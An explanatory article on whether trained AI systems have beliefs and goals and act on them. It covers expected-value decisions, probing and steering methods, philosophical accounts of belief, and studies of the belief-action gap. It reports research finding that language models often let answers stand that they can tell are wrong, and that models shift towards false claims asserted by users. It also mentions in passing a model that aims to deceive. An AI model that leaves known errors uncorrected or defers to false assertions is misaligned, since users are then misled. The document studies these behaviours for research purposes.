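# Beliefs and goal-directed action in learned AI systems

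## What do belief, goal and action mean in a trained network?

A learned AI system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error, rather than from rules that someone wrote out. Many of these systems now take actions as well as answer questions. They play against opponents, run commands on computers and deal with other programs. People tend to explain what a system did in the words they use about each other. They might say, for example, that it opened an attachment because it wanted to finish the job and believed the sender was a colleague. Researchers try to work out when such explanations are correct, how beliefs affect choices, and why a system that has the right information sometimes chooses badly.

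In the most minimal useful sense, a *belief* is any state that carries information about how things are and helps to select actions. A belief in this sense may or may not be conscious. Many philosophers require more than this, but *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of accounts of belief and desire already allow language agents (programs built around a language model) to have both.

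### Networks, activations and actions

Most learned systems of interest are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units arranged in *layers*, and each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called *weights*, until the outputs score better. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. *Activations* are the numbers that the intermediate layers compute while processing a particular input, so they change with every input. General knowledge, such as what malware is, has to be stored in the weights, while a belief about the sender of the current message has to appear in the activations.

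Language models are networks that take in text in small pieces called tokens and compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Nearly all of them use a design called the transformer. In their survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the transformer as a set of components that share one channel, the residual stream. Attention modules bring in information from other positions in the text, and blocks called multilayer perceptrons transform the information at each position. Both kinds of component add their results back into the stream, so the activation at layer ℓ is a running total:

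h(ℓ) = h(0) + everything that the components in layers 1 to ℓ have added

Here h(0) encodes the input. Because components add to the stream, a fact that one of them writes at layer 10 may still be there at layer 30, even if no later component uses it. A network can therefore carry information that does not affect its output.

Many current models also write a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the chain of thought can change what the model does next. It may not accurately describe the computation that produced the answer.

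What counts as an *action* depends on the set-up around the network. An action may be a move in a game. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, gave a language model a text map of a nine-by-nine grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal, and the model's action at each step was one of the four words for left, right, up and down. An action may also be a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that outside software carries out, such as a command to download a file. Or it may be a final answer with consequences, such as a vote or a medical recommendation. Reinforcement-learning agents, which are networks that learn by trial and error to collect reward, usually pick from a fixed set of moves and need not write text.

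### The belief-desire picture

On the usual account, which is much older than neural networks, an agent has beliefs about how things are and desires about how they should be, and it does what would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. In 1929, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1903–30) called a simple belief "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) explains that he told beliefs apart by their causes and effects. A chicken that avoids one kind of caterpillar after bad experiences with it believes, in Ramsey's sense, that such caterpillars are poisonous, even though it has no words for this. Ramsey also left inner feelings out of the analysis, arguing that people feel nothing in particular about the things they take most for granted.

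That makes the account easy to apply to a network, which may not put its information into words and whose feelings, if any, nobody can observe. The account also requires a belief to guide action, so a representation that doesn't guide action is not a belief, however accurate it is.

Beliefs come in degrees, and Ramsey tied the degree to the odds at which a person would bet, while granting that the tie is imperfect. In a short note of 1929, Ramsey, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, dropped the psychological reading of these degrees and treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. That theory has a simple form. Let s range over the ways things might be, let P(s) be the agent's degree of belief in each, and let U(a, s) be how good the result is, by the agent's own goals, if it takes action a when s is the case. The expected-value rule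 is then:

choose the action a that maximises Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

P represents the agent's beliefs and U represents its goals. In a reinforcement-learning agent, U can differ from the training reward, because a network shaped by that reward may not make choices that maximise it in a new situation.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent may accept a file from another agent. The file is useful if the sender is honest and harmful if the sender is hostile.

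| | Sender is honest | Sender is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +6 | −10 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

If p is P(hostile), accepting has an expected value of 6(1 − p) − 10p = 6 − 16p. Refusing is worth 0, so the agent should accept only if p is below 6/16, or 0.375.

An error in the agent's belief changes its choice only if it puts the belief on the wrong side of the threshold. If the evidence supports p = 0.1 and the agent believes 0.3, the expected value of accepting appears to be 1.2 instead of 4.4, but the agent accepts in both cases. If the evidence supports 0.3 and the agent believes 0.4, the error is half as large, but it changes the apparent expected value from 1.2 to −0.4 and reverses the choice. A reversal this close to the threshold loses little, because the two actions have nearly the same expected value there. A large loss requires a belief that is both far off and on the wrong side.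 For example, an agent that believes 0.3 when the evidence supports 0.9 accepts a file with an expected value of −8.4.

Language models usually sample their outputs at random from the probabilities they compute, so the same prompt can produce different actions on different runs. Researchers often soften the rule to allow for this. In Okcu and colleagues' version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where β sets how strictly the agent follows the values. With β = 1, the agent in the example accepts in about 99 per cent of runs at p = 0.1, 77 per cent at 0.3 and 40 per cent at 0.4. The error that was harmless under the strict rule can now affect the agent's action, and a single refusal at p = 0.3 is only weak evidence about its beliefs or goals. As β grows, the agent's behaviour approaches the sharp threshold again.

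Real models show both shapes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) offered models bets that gained r points if some event occurred and lost one point otherwise. A risk-neutral agent should take such a bet only if the event's probability is above 1/(r + 1). (The file example is a bet of this kind on honesty. With r = 0.6, the threshold is a 0.625 probability of honest, or 0.375 of hostile.) Weaker models followed their apparent beliefs loosely and drifted from the threshold the instructions implied, while the most capable ones came close to a sharp switch. For those capable models, a single inferred degree of belief per case predicted most choices. This is decent evidence that the belief-desire picture fits them, at least for one-off decisions about a yes-or-no fact.

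### Why one choice does not reveal a belief

An observer who sees an agent refuse the file can't tell from the refusal alone whether the agent distrusts the sender or cares more about the damage. An agent with p = 0.5 and a loss of 10 values accepting at −2, so it refuses. An agent with p = 0.2 and a loss of 30 thinks the sender is probably honest, but it values accepting at −1.2 and also refuses.

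More observations can distinguish some agents but not others. If the gain from an honest file rises from 6 to 8, the second agent accepts and the first still refuses. But a third agent, with p = 0.2 and a loss of 40, accepts only when the gain exceeds 10. The first agent has the same threshold, so no change in the gain will separate them. Each agent's threshold is the odds of hostility multiplied by the loss, and the observer can infer only that product.

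This is a small instance of a general problem. Savage's theorem, a classical result in decision theory, shows that an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences must act as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function under some set of probabilities, and those probabilities are a natural candidate for its beliefs. But as Wilder points out in an essay on the psychology of language models, an observer can rationalise any behaviour by crediting the agent with strange enough beliefs and preferences. Attributing beliefs and preferences to an agent is therefore informative only given some standard of what a rational agent in its position ought to believe.

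In practice, researchers try to establish either the goal or the belief separately from the action. For the goal, they can state the payoffs in the prompt, as Smolin and Wilder did, and hope that the model adopts them. For the belief, the simplest method is to ask the model about the fact in question, and its answer is a *reported belief*. Researchers can also decode an estimate of the fact from the network's activations, which is an *internal belief*. The two beliefs can differ from each other, and either can be inconsistent with the action. Comparing them formally with a model's choices takes some care.

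### Tools for looking inside

Work on internal beliefs relies on four basic tools. A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a fact, such as whether the sender is hostile, from a network's activations. *Steering* means adding a vector to the activations during a run to strengthen or weaken what they represent. *Ablation* means removing a component, or one direction in the activations, to see what depends on it. *Patching* means replacing part of one run, either activations or text, with the matching part of another run and measuring how the output changes. *MURANO* (2026), a paper on software for such experiments, describes the activation version of patching.

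In the file example, a researcher might train a probe to tell honest senders from hostile ones, using runs where the sender's type is known. The researcher could then take the activations the probe reads in a hostile run, patch them into an honest run and see whether the agent now refuses. The patching matters because, as Barez and colleagues stress, a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, though interventions have pitfalls too.

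### Three sources of a bad choice

Suppose the evidence supports p = 0.6. Accepting is then worth −3.6, so the agent should refuse, but it accepts. It may have a wrong belief, such as p = 0.1, which would make accepting sensible. It may estimate p correctly but have an unsuitable goal. For example, if it counts the harm from a hostile file as a loss of only 2, it values accepting at 1.2. Or it may have the right belief and a suitable goal but accept anyway, because the belief does not govern the action.

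Okcu and colleagues draw the same distinction for language-model agents. It matters in practice because each failure needs a different repair. Better evidence about senders would help the agent with the wrong belief but do little for an agent that already has the probability right.

A natural measure of the third failure is the *belief-action gap*, the difference in expected payoff between the best action given the belief attributed to a model and the action the model takes. For the agent that accepts at p = 0.6 with a loss of 10, the gap is 3.6. For the agent that wrongly believes 0.1, the gap is zero, since accepting is the best action given that belief. Bad luck does not add to the gap either. An agent that accepts at a well-founded p = 0.3 will accept a hostile file three times in ten, but accepting is still the best action given its belief. Knowing each sender's type in advance would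 raise its expected payoff from 1.2 to 4.2. Okcu and colleagues treat this difference, the value of perfect information, separately from the gap.

The measure depends on attributing the right belief and goal to the agent. If an observer assumes a loss of 10 for an agent that counts the loss as 2, the observer's mistake about the goal will look like the agent's failure to act on its belief. The clearest examples are therefore choices that hardly any goal could favour. Okcu and colleagues give three from their grid world, where walking into a wall leaves the agent where it was. In each, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose it. Okcu and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and make no claim about how often this happens. The reports came from separate queries about the same map, so they show that the model could work out that the way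 was blocked, but not that this information was active in the network when it chose the move.

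## When does information inside a network count as a belief?

Suppose an agent in a grid world like the one Okcu and colleagues used is beside a locked door, and the key is elsewhere. A probe on the agent's activations gives a 95 per cent probability that the door is locked. The agent selects the move into the door, stays in place, and selects the same move again. Whether it believes the door is locked depends on what a belief has to do, and the main accounts of belief disagree about that.

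On the least demanding account, carrying the information is enough. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects this old philosophical idea with probing. If representing something means carrying information about it, a successful probe is evidence of representation, and nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. On this account, the agent represents the door as locked. But this sets a very low bar. If the map in the prompt marks the door with an L, the probe may only recover that letter, and a photograph of the map carries the same information without having beliefs.

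### A distribution that suffices for choosing well

Game theorists use "belief" for a probability distribution over things a player can't observe, such as an opponent's cards. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) apply this usage to language models, defining a belief as a distribution over hidden variables that is sufficient for making the best decision.

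"Sufficient" means that an agent with the distribution would choose no better if it also had the observations behind it. Suppose that fetching the key and then going through the door takes six moves. Trying the door first takes one move if it is unlocked and seven if it is locked, so it takes 1 + 6p moves on average, where p is the probability that the door is locked. Trying first is worthwhile only if p is below 5/6. The agent needs p to make this choice, but it doesn't need to remember how it arrived at p. At p = 0.95, trying first is a small mistake, because it takes 6.7 moves on average instead of 6. Once the agent has seen that the door is locked, each further try wastes a whole move.

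This definition doesn't require the agent to use the distribution, so the agent at the door has the belief but fails to act on it. Sobotka and colleagues train linear probes on activations at the last token before the action. They treat the result as the most accurate information that a linear probe can extract at that point, whether or not the model uses it well. They add that beliefs in this sense may differ from what philosophers of mind mean by beliefs.

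They also checked whether the probes were only recovering information already stated in the prompt. To do this, they trained linear predictors, like the probes, directly on that information. These predictors came close to the probes only in estimating an opponent's fixed mix of moves, which takes little more than counting. They stayed near chance on the opponent's type, which takes more calculation, so in that case the activations held something the model had computed.

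*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) looks for similar distributions outside games, using hidden Markov models, which move at random between unseen states and emit a visible symbol at each step. The belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. It can contain more than a prediction of the next symbol, because two belief states can give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Across 40 such processes, linear probes decoded more about the belief state than next-symbol predictions could account for, and the size of the surplus tracked what the theory predicts. The surplus was zero, as expected, in one process where the belief state and the next-symbol predictions are linearly equivalent. This is good evidence that language models compute such distributions, at least for simple processes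 and after thousands of symbols, but it doesn't show what the models do with them.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds the requirement that the system use the information. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding takes these conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and turns each into a test. The examples are linguistic, such as whether a noun is singular, but the same tests apply to properties of other things, such as doors.

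The test for information is a successful probe. Let Z be whether the door is locked and h the activations. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the door, in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's expected loss, on the standard cross-entropy measure, cannot fall below H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees a certain amount of information. If half of all doors are locked, H(Z) is one bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the door.

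To test whether a network uses a piece of information, a researcher removes it, leaves everything else alone and checks whether performance gets worse. In the door case, that means editing the activations until the probe's accuracy falls from 95 per cent towards 50. Nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The edit has to make every plausible probe for the lock less certain while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties, such as the agent's position, almost unchanged. If the edit misses one of the ways in which the network encodes the lock, the later layers may keep using it, and the researcher will wrongly infer from the unchanged behaviour that the information was not used. If the edit disturbs the network's information about the agent's position, the agent may fail for an unrelated reason. Performance also has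 to get worse in the expected way. An agent that has lost only its information about locks should treat locked and unlocked doors alike, but it should not start walking into walls.

Harding suggests looking at inputs on which the system succeeds. An agent that already walks into a locked door can't do much worse, so that case is a poor test. If the agent avoids other locked doors, and the edit makes it walk into them, it uses the information in those cases. If none of its moves depends on the information, the agent doesn't represent the lock for the purpose of moving, however accurate the probe is.

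To test for misrepresentation, the researcher takes cases where the agent fails, edits the activations so that the probes give the true answer, and checks whether the behaviour improves. The edit would help an agent that walks into a locked door because its activations encode "unlocked". Here the probes are already right, so there is almost nothing to correct and misrepresentation can't explain the failure. Harding includes this condition because an account of representation should help to explain errors as well as successes. Some accounts of information leave no room for error. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes, a state can carry the information that a door is locked only if the door is locked.

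*Representation in large language models* (2025) disagrees with Harding on two points. It drops the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. It also avoids tying representation to a task, at least in a general account. The second disagreement affects the door case because, for Harding, the same activations can represent the lock when the task is to answer questions but not when the task is to move.

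### Four standards for a belief

A network can represent whether a noun is singular or plural, but that representation is not a belief, so an account of belief must require more than representation. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model partly because they thought the usual behavioural methods were unpromising. For example, economists can measure people's beliefs by paying them for good forecasts, but a language model can't receive money.

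*Accuracy* requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer, since true beliefs are supposed to explain its success. Accuracy alone is not enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones well, but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60. The probes had detected something that coincides with truth in simple affirmative sentences. A probe for locked doors could go wrong in the same way if every locked door in its training data were red.

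*Coherence* requires the beliefs to fit together. A high probability for "the door is locked" should come with a low one for "the door is not locked", and rewording a sentence should not change its probability. The same decoding method should also work on combinations of sentences. But properties other than truth are coherent too. A network might track whether most Westerners believe a sentence, and a probe trained only for coherence could find that instead.

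*Uniformity* requires one decoding method to work across subjects, so a method developed on cities must also work on doors. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this demand is pragmatic. A network that stored truth differently for each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not decode them on a new subject. They also cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false can differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

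*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation in a way that suits a belief when choosing its output. In one of their examples, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it recommend the newspaper, that is evidence of use. The use of a belief is harder to test than the use of grammatical information, because the right effect depends on what the model is trying to do. A model that aims to deceive and one that aims to inform both benefit from true beliefs but behave quite differently.

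The representation in the agent at the door meets the standard for accuracy and may meet those for coherence and uniformity. Judging by the agent's moves, it does not meet the standard for use. Because the standards come in degrees, the representation is a poor candidate for a belief, but a better one if the agent relies on it for something else.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) apply all four standards to decoder-only language models, the usual next-token predictors. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on single attention heads, the separate units within an attention module. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which is evidence of use. Training the probes on diverse data gave truth directions that were consistent across domains. The results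 were particularly encouraging for single heads.

Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence across models. They measured it with calibrated probes, whose stated probabilities should match how often they are right, and by testing probes across datasets. Incoherence makes it hard to put a number on a belief. Suppose "the door is locked" decodes to 0.95 and "the door is not locked" to 0.4. These can't both be right, because they add up to more than 1, so the expected-value rule has no single p to use. A researcher who picks the first number will find a belief-action gap that might disappear with the second.

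### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists start from behaviour instead. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe a version of this view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, on which a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. No particular internal state has to correspond to each belief. The view goes back to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett held that a system whose behaviour is well predicted in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*). Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the approach to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*

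On this view, an interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of everything the agent does, so the probe does not settle what the agent believes. Walking into the door makes sense if the agent wants to get through and believes that the door is open. If the agent treats all doors alike and never looks for a key, the interpreter has no reason to credit it with a belief about the lock. If it usually goes to find the key, the better interpretation is that it believes the door is locked and walked into it by mistake. An agent that keeps switching between the two patterns, when nothing in its circumstances explains why, may be too disorganised to have any belief about the lock.

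Wilder asks whether beliefs belong to the underlying model, to the model with a particular prompt, or to the model with a whole conversation in its context. Suppose a model correctly says in one conversation that the door is locked, but walks into it in another. If the two conversations involve different agents running on the same weights, the first agent believes the door is locked and the second doesn't, so neither fails to act on its own belief.

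### Does looking inside require behaviour first?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal methods are too fragile to establish beliefs without grounding in behaviour. They worry partly that researchers find the concepts they look for. In networks trained on the board game Othello, probing for black and white squares gives very different results from probing for whose turn it is. A probe for "locked" might likewise be tracking "impassable" or "I have no key", if either coincides with "locked" throughout the data.

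Their main argument concerns acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. During a trial, for example, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent. Beliefs and acceptances both affect behaviour, are fairly coherent and occur across many subjects, so a representation could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards and still be an acceptance. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. A belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one context to another, while an acceptance shifts with the practical stakes. Probing a fixed set of labelled statements can't reveal that difference.

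Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin with what models do in many different settings, citing a precedent from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark using an electric field. Scientists first studied the fish's responses by applying signals to the whole body. They realised that prey produce much narrower signals only after watching the fish catch prey. When they applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

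Defenders of internal methods can reply that this is an argument for better experiments with probes. A researcher could raise the penalty for bumping into the door from one move to twenty, without changing the evidence, and check whether the decoded probability stays at 0.95. The researcher could then let the agent watch someone open the door and check whether the probability falls. A state that changes with the evidence but not with the penalty looks like a belief. This would be hard to establish from behaviour alone, since a higher penalty changes the best action even when the belief stays the same. Friedman and Duede concede that internal work is worth pursuing, and say only that it is neither the whole story nor the largest part of it. They are right that a good probe score doesn't establish a belief. Their case has also grown stronger since 2024, when Herrmann and Levinstein could describe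 the behaviour of language models as quite limited, because agents that write code and send email give researchers much more to observe.

### What the belief-action gap is a gap between

The table compares three agents whose activations all carry the information that the door is locked. How the accounts classify an agent at the door depends on what it does at other times. Harding's account addresses whether the agent represents the lock, while the others address whether it believes that the door is locked.

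| Account | Nothing it does depends on the lock | It answers correctly but always walks into locked doors | It usually fetches the key but failed to this time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Game-theoretic usage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harding | No | For answering, not for moving | Yes |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Hardly | To some degree | Yes, if the other standards hold |
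| Interpretationism | No | Unclear | Yes |

If use is part of belief, as it is on Ramsey's account, the first agent has no belief about the lock. It never uses its "internal belief", so it isn't failing to act on a belief, and "information-action gap" would be a better name for its problem. In the game-theoretic sense, "internal belief" is accurate for all three agents, because a belief in that sense doesn't have to affect what the agent does.

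The phrase also makes sense on the stricter accounts if we judge use over a range of situations and the gap between belief and action on a single occasion. The third agent's representation of the lock regularly guides its moves, so it counts as a belief even though the agent failed to act on it this time. The second agent is the hard case, and it resembles language models that describe a situation correctly and then choose badly.

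Each further bump wastes one move whichever account is right, so the measured loss is the same. An observer who sees only the failure at the door can't tell the first agent from the third. But the two need different repairs, because the first has never had a connection between its information and its moves, while the third has one that something interfered with.

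## How can researchers tell whether a belief causes an action?

Researchers need a causal test to find out whether the agent at the locked door ever uses its information about the lock. A belief causes an action if the agent would have acted differently had its belief been different and everything else the same. Ideally, a researcher would change only the belief and watch what the agent does. All available methods fall short of that ideal, some much more than others.

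### Decoding

A successful probe can show that information is available at a particular layer and token, but the probe also learns from its training data and may pick up things the network never computed.

One check is a control task. The researcher gives each room in a game a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network's computation doesn't depend on the labels, so any success comes from the probe memorising which room is which. A probe that scores 95 per cent on locks and 55 per cent on random labels is reading something from the network, but one that scores 95 and 90 may have memorised the locked rooms. Another check is a raw-input baseline like the one Sobotka and colleagues used.

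A probe that passes both checks still doesn't establish that the model uses the information. A probe that fails shows even less, because the information may be at another layer or token, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

Decoding an agent's beliefs is more informative when those beliefs are false. If the agent acts on its beliefs, its actions should match the decoded belief rather than the facts. Such a match is evidence against the possibility that the agent's actions track the facts by some separate route, but it is still only a correlation, because something else could cause both the belief and the action.

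### Steering: why models take back their answers

Steering gives stronger causal evidence than observation alone because the researcher changes the activations. If the action then changes in the way one would expect from the belief's content, the steered direction can influence that action.

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) used both methods to study why language models so rarely retract wrong answers. In one example, a model is asked to name a politician born in New York City and answers "Hillary Clinton". Yang and Jia kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separate questions, such as where Clinton was born. They then let the model continue writing after the answer. On these questions, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26 per cent of its wrong answers, OLMo 2 7B 13 per cent and Qwen2.5 7B 11 per cent. On a second set of questions, about the children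 of celebrities, no model retracted more than 15 per cent.

The models let answers stand that they could tell were wrong, but much of this apparent gap between belief and action was a conflict between two beliefs, the one the model reported in a separate conversation and the one it had while answering. To examine the belief it had while answering, Yang and Jia trained linear probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers on three unrelated question sets, then applied them to the activations just after the model's answer. The probes were poor at predicting whether the answer was correct but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. When a model let a wrong answer stand, its activations tended to encode that the answer was right.

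For the steering experiment, Yang and Jia used the same unrelated questions to compute a vector at each layer:

v = (mean activation after correct answers) − (mean activation after incorrect answers)

The researchers added or subtracted a multiple of v only at the last token of the answer. Subtracting it, which should make the model treat its answer as wrong, raised the retraction rate above 70 per cent in all three models. Adding it brought the rate close to zero. The steered models also retracted correct answers, as expected if retraction depends on what the model believes rather than on what is true.

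Steering might have changed how often Llama retracted its answers only by changing whether it kept writing. Without steering, Llama ended its reply immediately after the answer in 74 per cent of runs on the first question set, which left no chance for a retraction. Subtracting v cut this to 0.2 per cent. Yang and Jia therefore added the word "is" after the answer to force the model to continue. Retraction of wrong answers then rose to 57 per cent without steering, so stopping early had prevented some retractions. But steering still moved the figure to 97 per cent in one direction and 32 per cent in the other.

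Yang and Jia then used patching to find out how steering worked. In an attention module, *weights* set how much a position draws on each earlier token, and *value vectors* set what it draws. Copying the steered weights into an unsteered run of Llama raised retraction of wrong answers only from 57 to 59 per cent. Copying the value vectors raised it to 98 per cent, as much as full steering did. On the celebrity questions, copying the value vectors raised retraction from 14 to 56 per cent, while full steering raised it to 82. Steering thus seems to work mainly by changing the information that later positions draw from the answer, and much less by changing how much they attend to it.

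The link also held after further training. After Yang and Jia trained Llama to state whether its answer was correct, it retracted 85 per cent of wrong answers on the first question set. The original probes tracked correctness better than before, and the original steering vectors still worked.

I find it hard to explain all this without a state that means roughly "this answer is wrong" and that drives retraction.

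The vector came from data that contained no retractions, which suggests that it doesn't merely encode a tendency to apologise. But Yang and Jia tested only small models giving short factual answers, and they left out reasoning models, which retract often.

Steering can also change an action for reasons unrelated to the belief. A large enough vector may disrupt the model generally or just make a particular word more likely. Researchers can check for this by adding random vectors of the same size, steering in the opposite direction and measuring behaviour that the belief should not affect. A failure may only mean that the vector was too weak or applied in the wrong place. OLMo, for example, needed steering at later layers than the other two models, so a test restricted to early layers could have missed the effect.

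### Belief Dominance

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) followed two competing answers through the chains of thought of Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. In their factual task, a prompt might falsely state that George Auriol worked in London and then ask where he worked. Without the false statement, the model answers "Paris". In their pronoun task, the model had to decide what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen". The model reasoned in writing and then gave a final answer, which the researchers counted as its action.

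They define a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in the activations in response to an input. To test whether an activation h encodes London, they copy it into a separate run of the same model on the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", where it replaces the activation for "x". They repeat this at several layers and let the model write. The score ψ(h, London) is 1 if "London" appears in any of the resulting texts and 0 otherwise. The *Belief Dominance* of a belief b during a stretch of reasoning g is the average score:

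BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) Σᵢ Σ_ℓ ψ(h(i, ℓ), b)

Here |g| is the number of tokens, L is the number of layers, and h(i, ℓ) is the activation at token i and layer ℓ. In practice, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues average only over a band of middle-to-upper layers and the tokens where at least one of the two answers could be decoded. They subtract one answer's dominance from the other's. If 90 of 200 activations yield "Paris" and 30 yield "London", the difference is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30 in favour of Paris.

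The table gives the median difference in the factual task. It is positive when the model favours the answer it already knew and negative when it favours the false one.

| Prompt | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| False answer mentioned in passing | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False answer attributed to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| False answer stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
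| False answer attributed to *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The second row serves as a control because its prompts mention the wrong answer without asserting it, as in "Ankara is a city. What is the capital of Afghanistan?" These prompts move the measure much less than assertions do. Effects in the pronoun task went the same way but were smaller. In both tasks, the difference was generally positive when the model gave the answer it favoured without manipulation and negative when it gave the other one.

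To test for causation, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues strengthened the answer the model had not chosen. They took an activation encoding this answer from a token where no layer encoded the chosen answer, and added it to the model's activations at every tenth token of the reasoning. They then measured the *logit margin*, the model's raw score for one answer minus its score for the other, just before the final answer. The margin moved in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of trials across the two models, two tasks and two directions, against a chance level of 50 per cent.

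These figures count every trial in which the margin moved towards the losing answer, even if the model's preference stayed the same. A fall from 6 to 5 in the margin in favour of Paris would count as a success, so a success rate of up to 85 per cent does not mean that up to 85 per cent of answers flipped. The chance level is also open to question. Because the experiment always strengthened the losing answer, a disturbance that only made the model less confident would also tend to produce a success. Testing random vectors of the same size would show how much of the effect this explains, but Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues describe no such control.

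The finding that beliefs drive action may look circular, because the paper defines beliefs functionally, as states that guide behaviour. The paper replies that its definition requires a representation to guide only the immediate steps of generation, not to systematically affect the final decision. This reply is fair as far as it goes, because a concept can shape the next few words of reasoning without affecting the answer.

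A separate concern remains, because the measure detects the word "London" and the action is to write that same word. The reasoning text may also name London repeatedly, and activations at those tokens would encode the word whatever the model believed. Counting how often each answer appears in the text might predict the final answer just as well. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave a comparison between the internal measure and the written reasoning to future work. They point out that averaging over the whole text reduces the weight of a passing "not London", but the measure still detects a concept, not the claim that Auriol worked there.

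They also tested whether models can monitor these states. After seeing 30 labelled examples, a model had to rate an answer's dominance as low, medium or high, without being told what the labels meant. In the factual task, accuracy was between 42 and 54 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. In the pronoun task, Gemma did somewhat better than chance and Llama did not. Injecting an activation for the false answer without changing the text raised Gemma's share of "high" ratings for that answer from 17 to 47 per cent in the factual task. This is preliminary evidence that the models' ratings depend on their internal states, but it covers only reports, not other actions.

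### The Jacobian lens

A more telling experiment would change a belief that the model never puts into words and look for a different word in the answer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran experiments of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models, using a method they call the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, they compute the average effect of its activations on the final layer:

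J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

The average E runs over a thousand prompts, over positions t in each prompt, and over the same and all later positions t′. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's own output step:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

W is the unembedding, the matrix that turns final activations into a score for every token. Norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ) and works less well in early layers.

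The averaging matters because an activation for "spider" can have different effects in different prompts. It might promote "8" in a question about legs and "web" in a question about homes, but its common effect over many prompts is to make the model more likely to say "spider". The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, consider averaging central to the method because it separates what a model is ready to report from what happens to show up in one particular output.

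One of the prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swaps of this kind changed the model's top answer to the predicted one in 70 per cent of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

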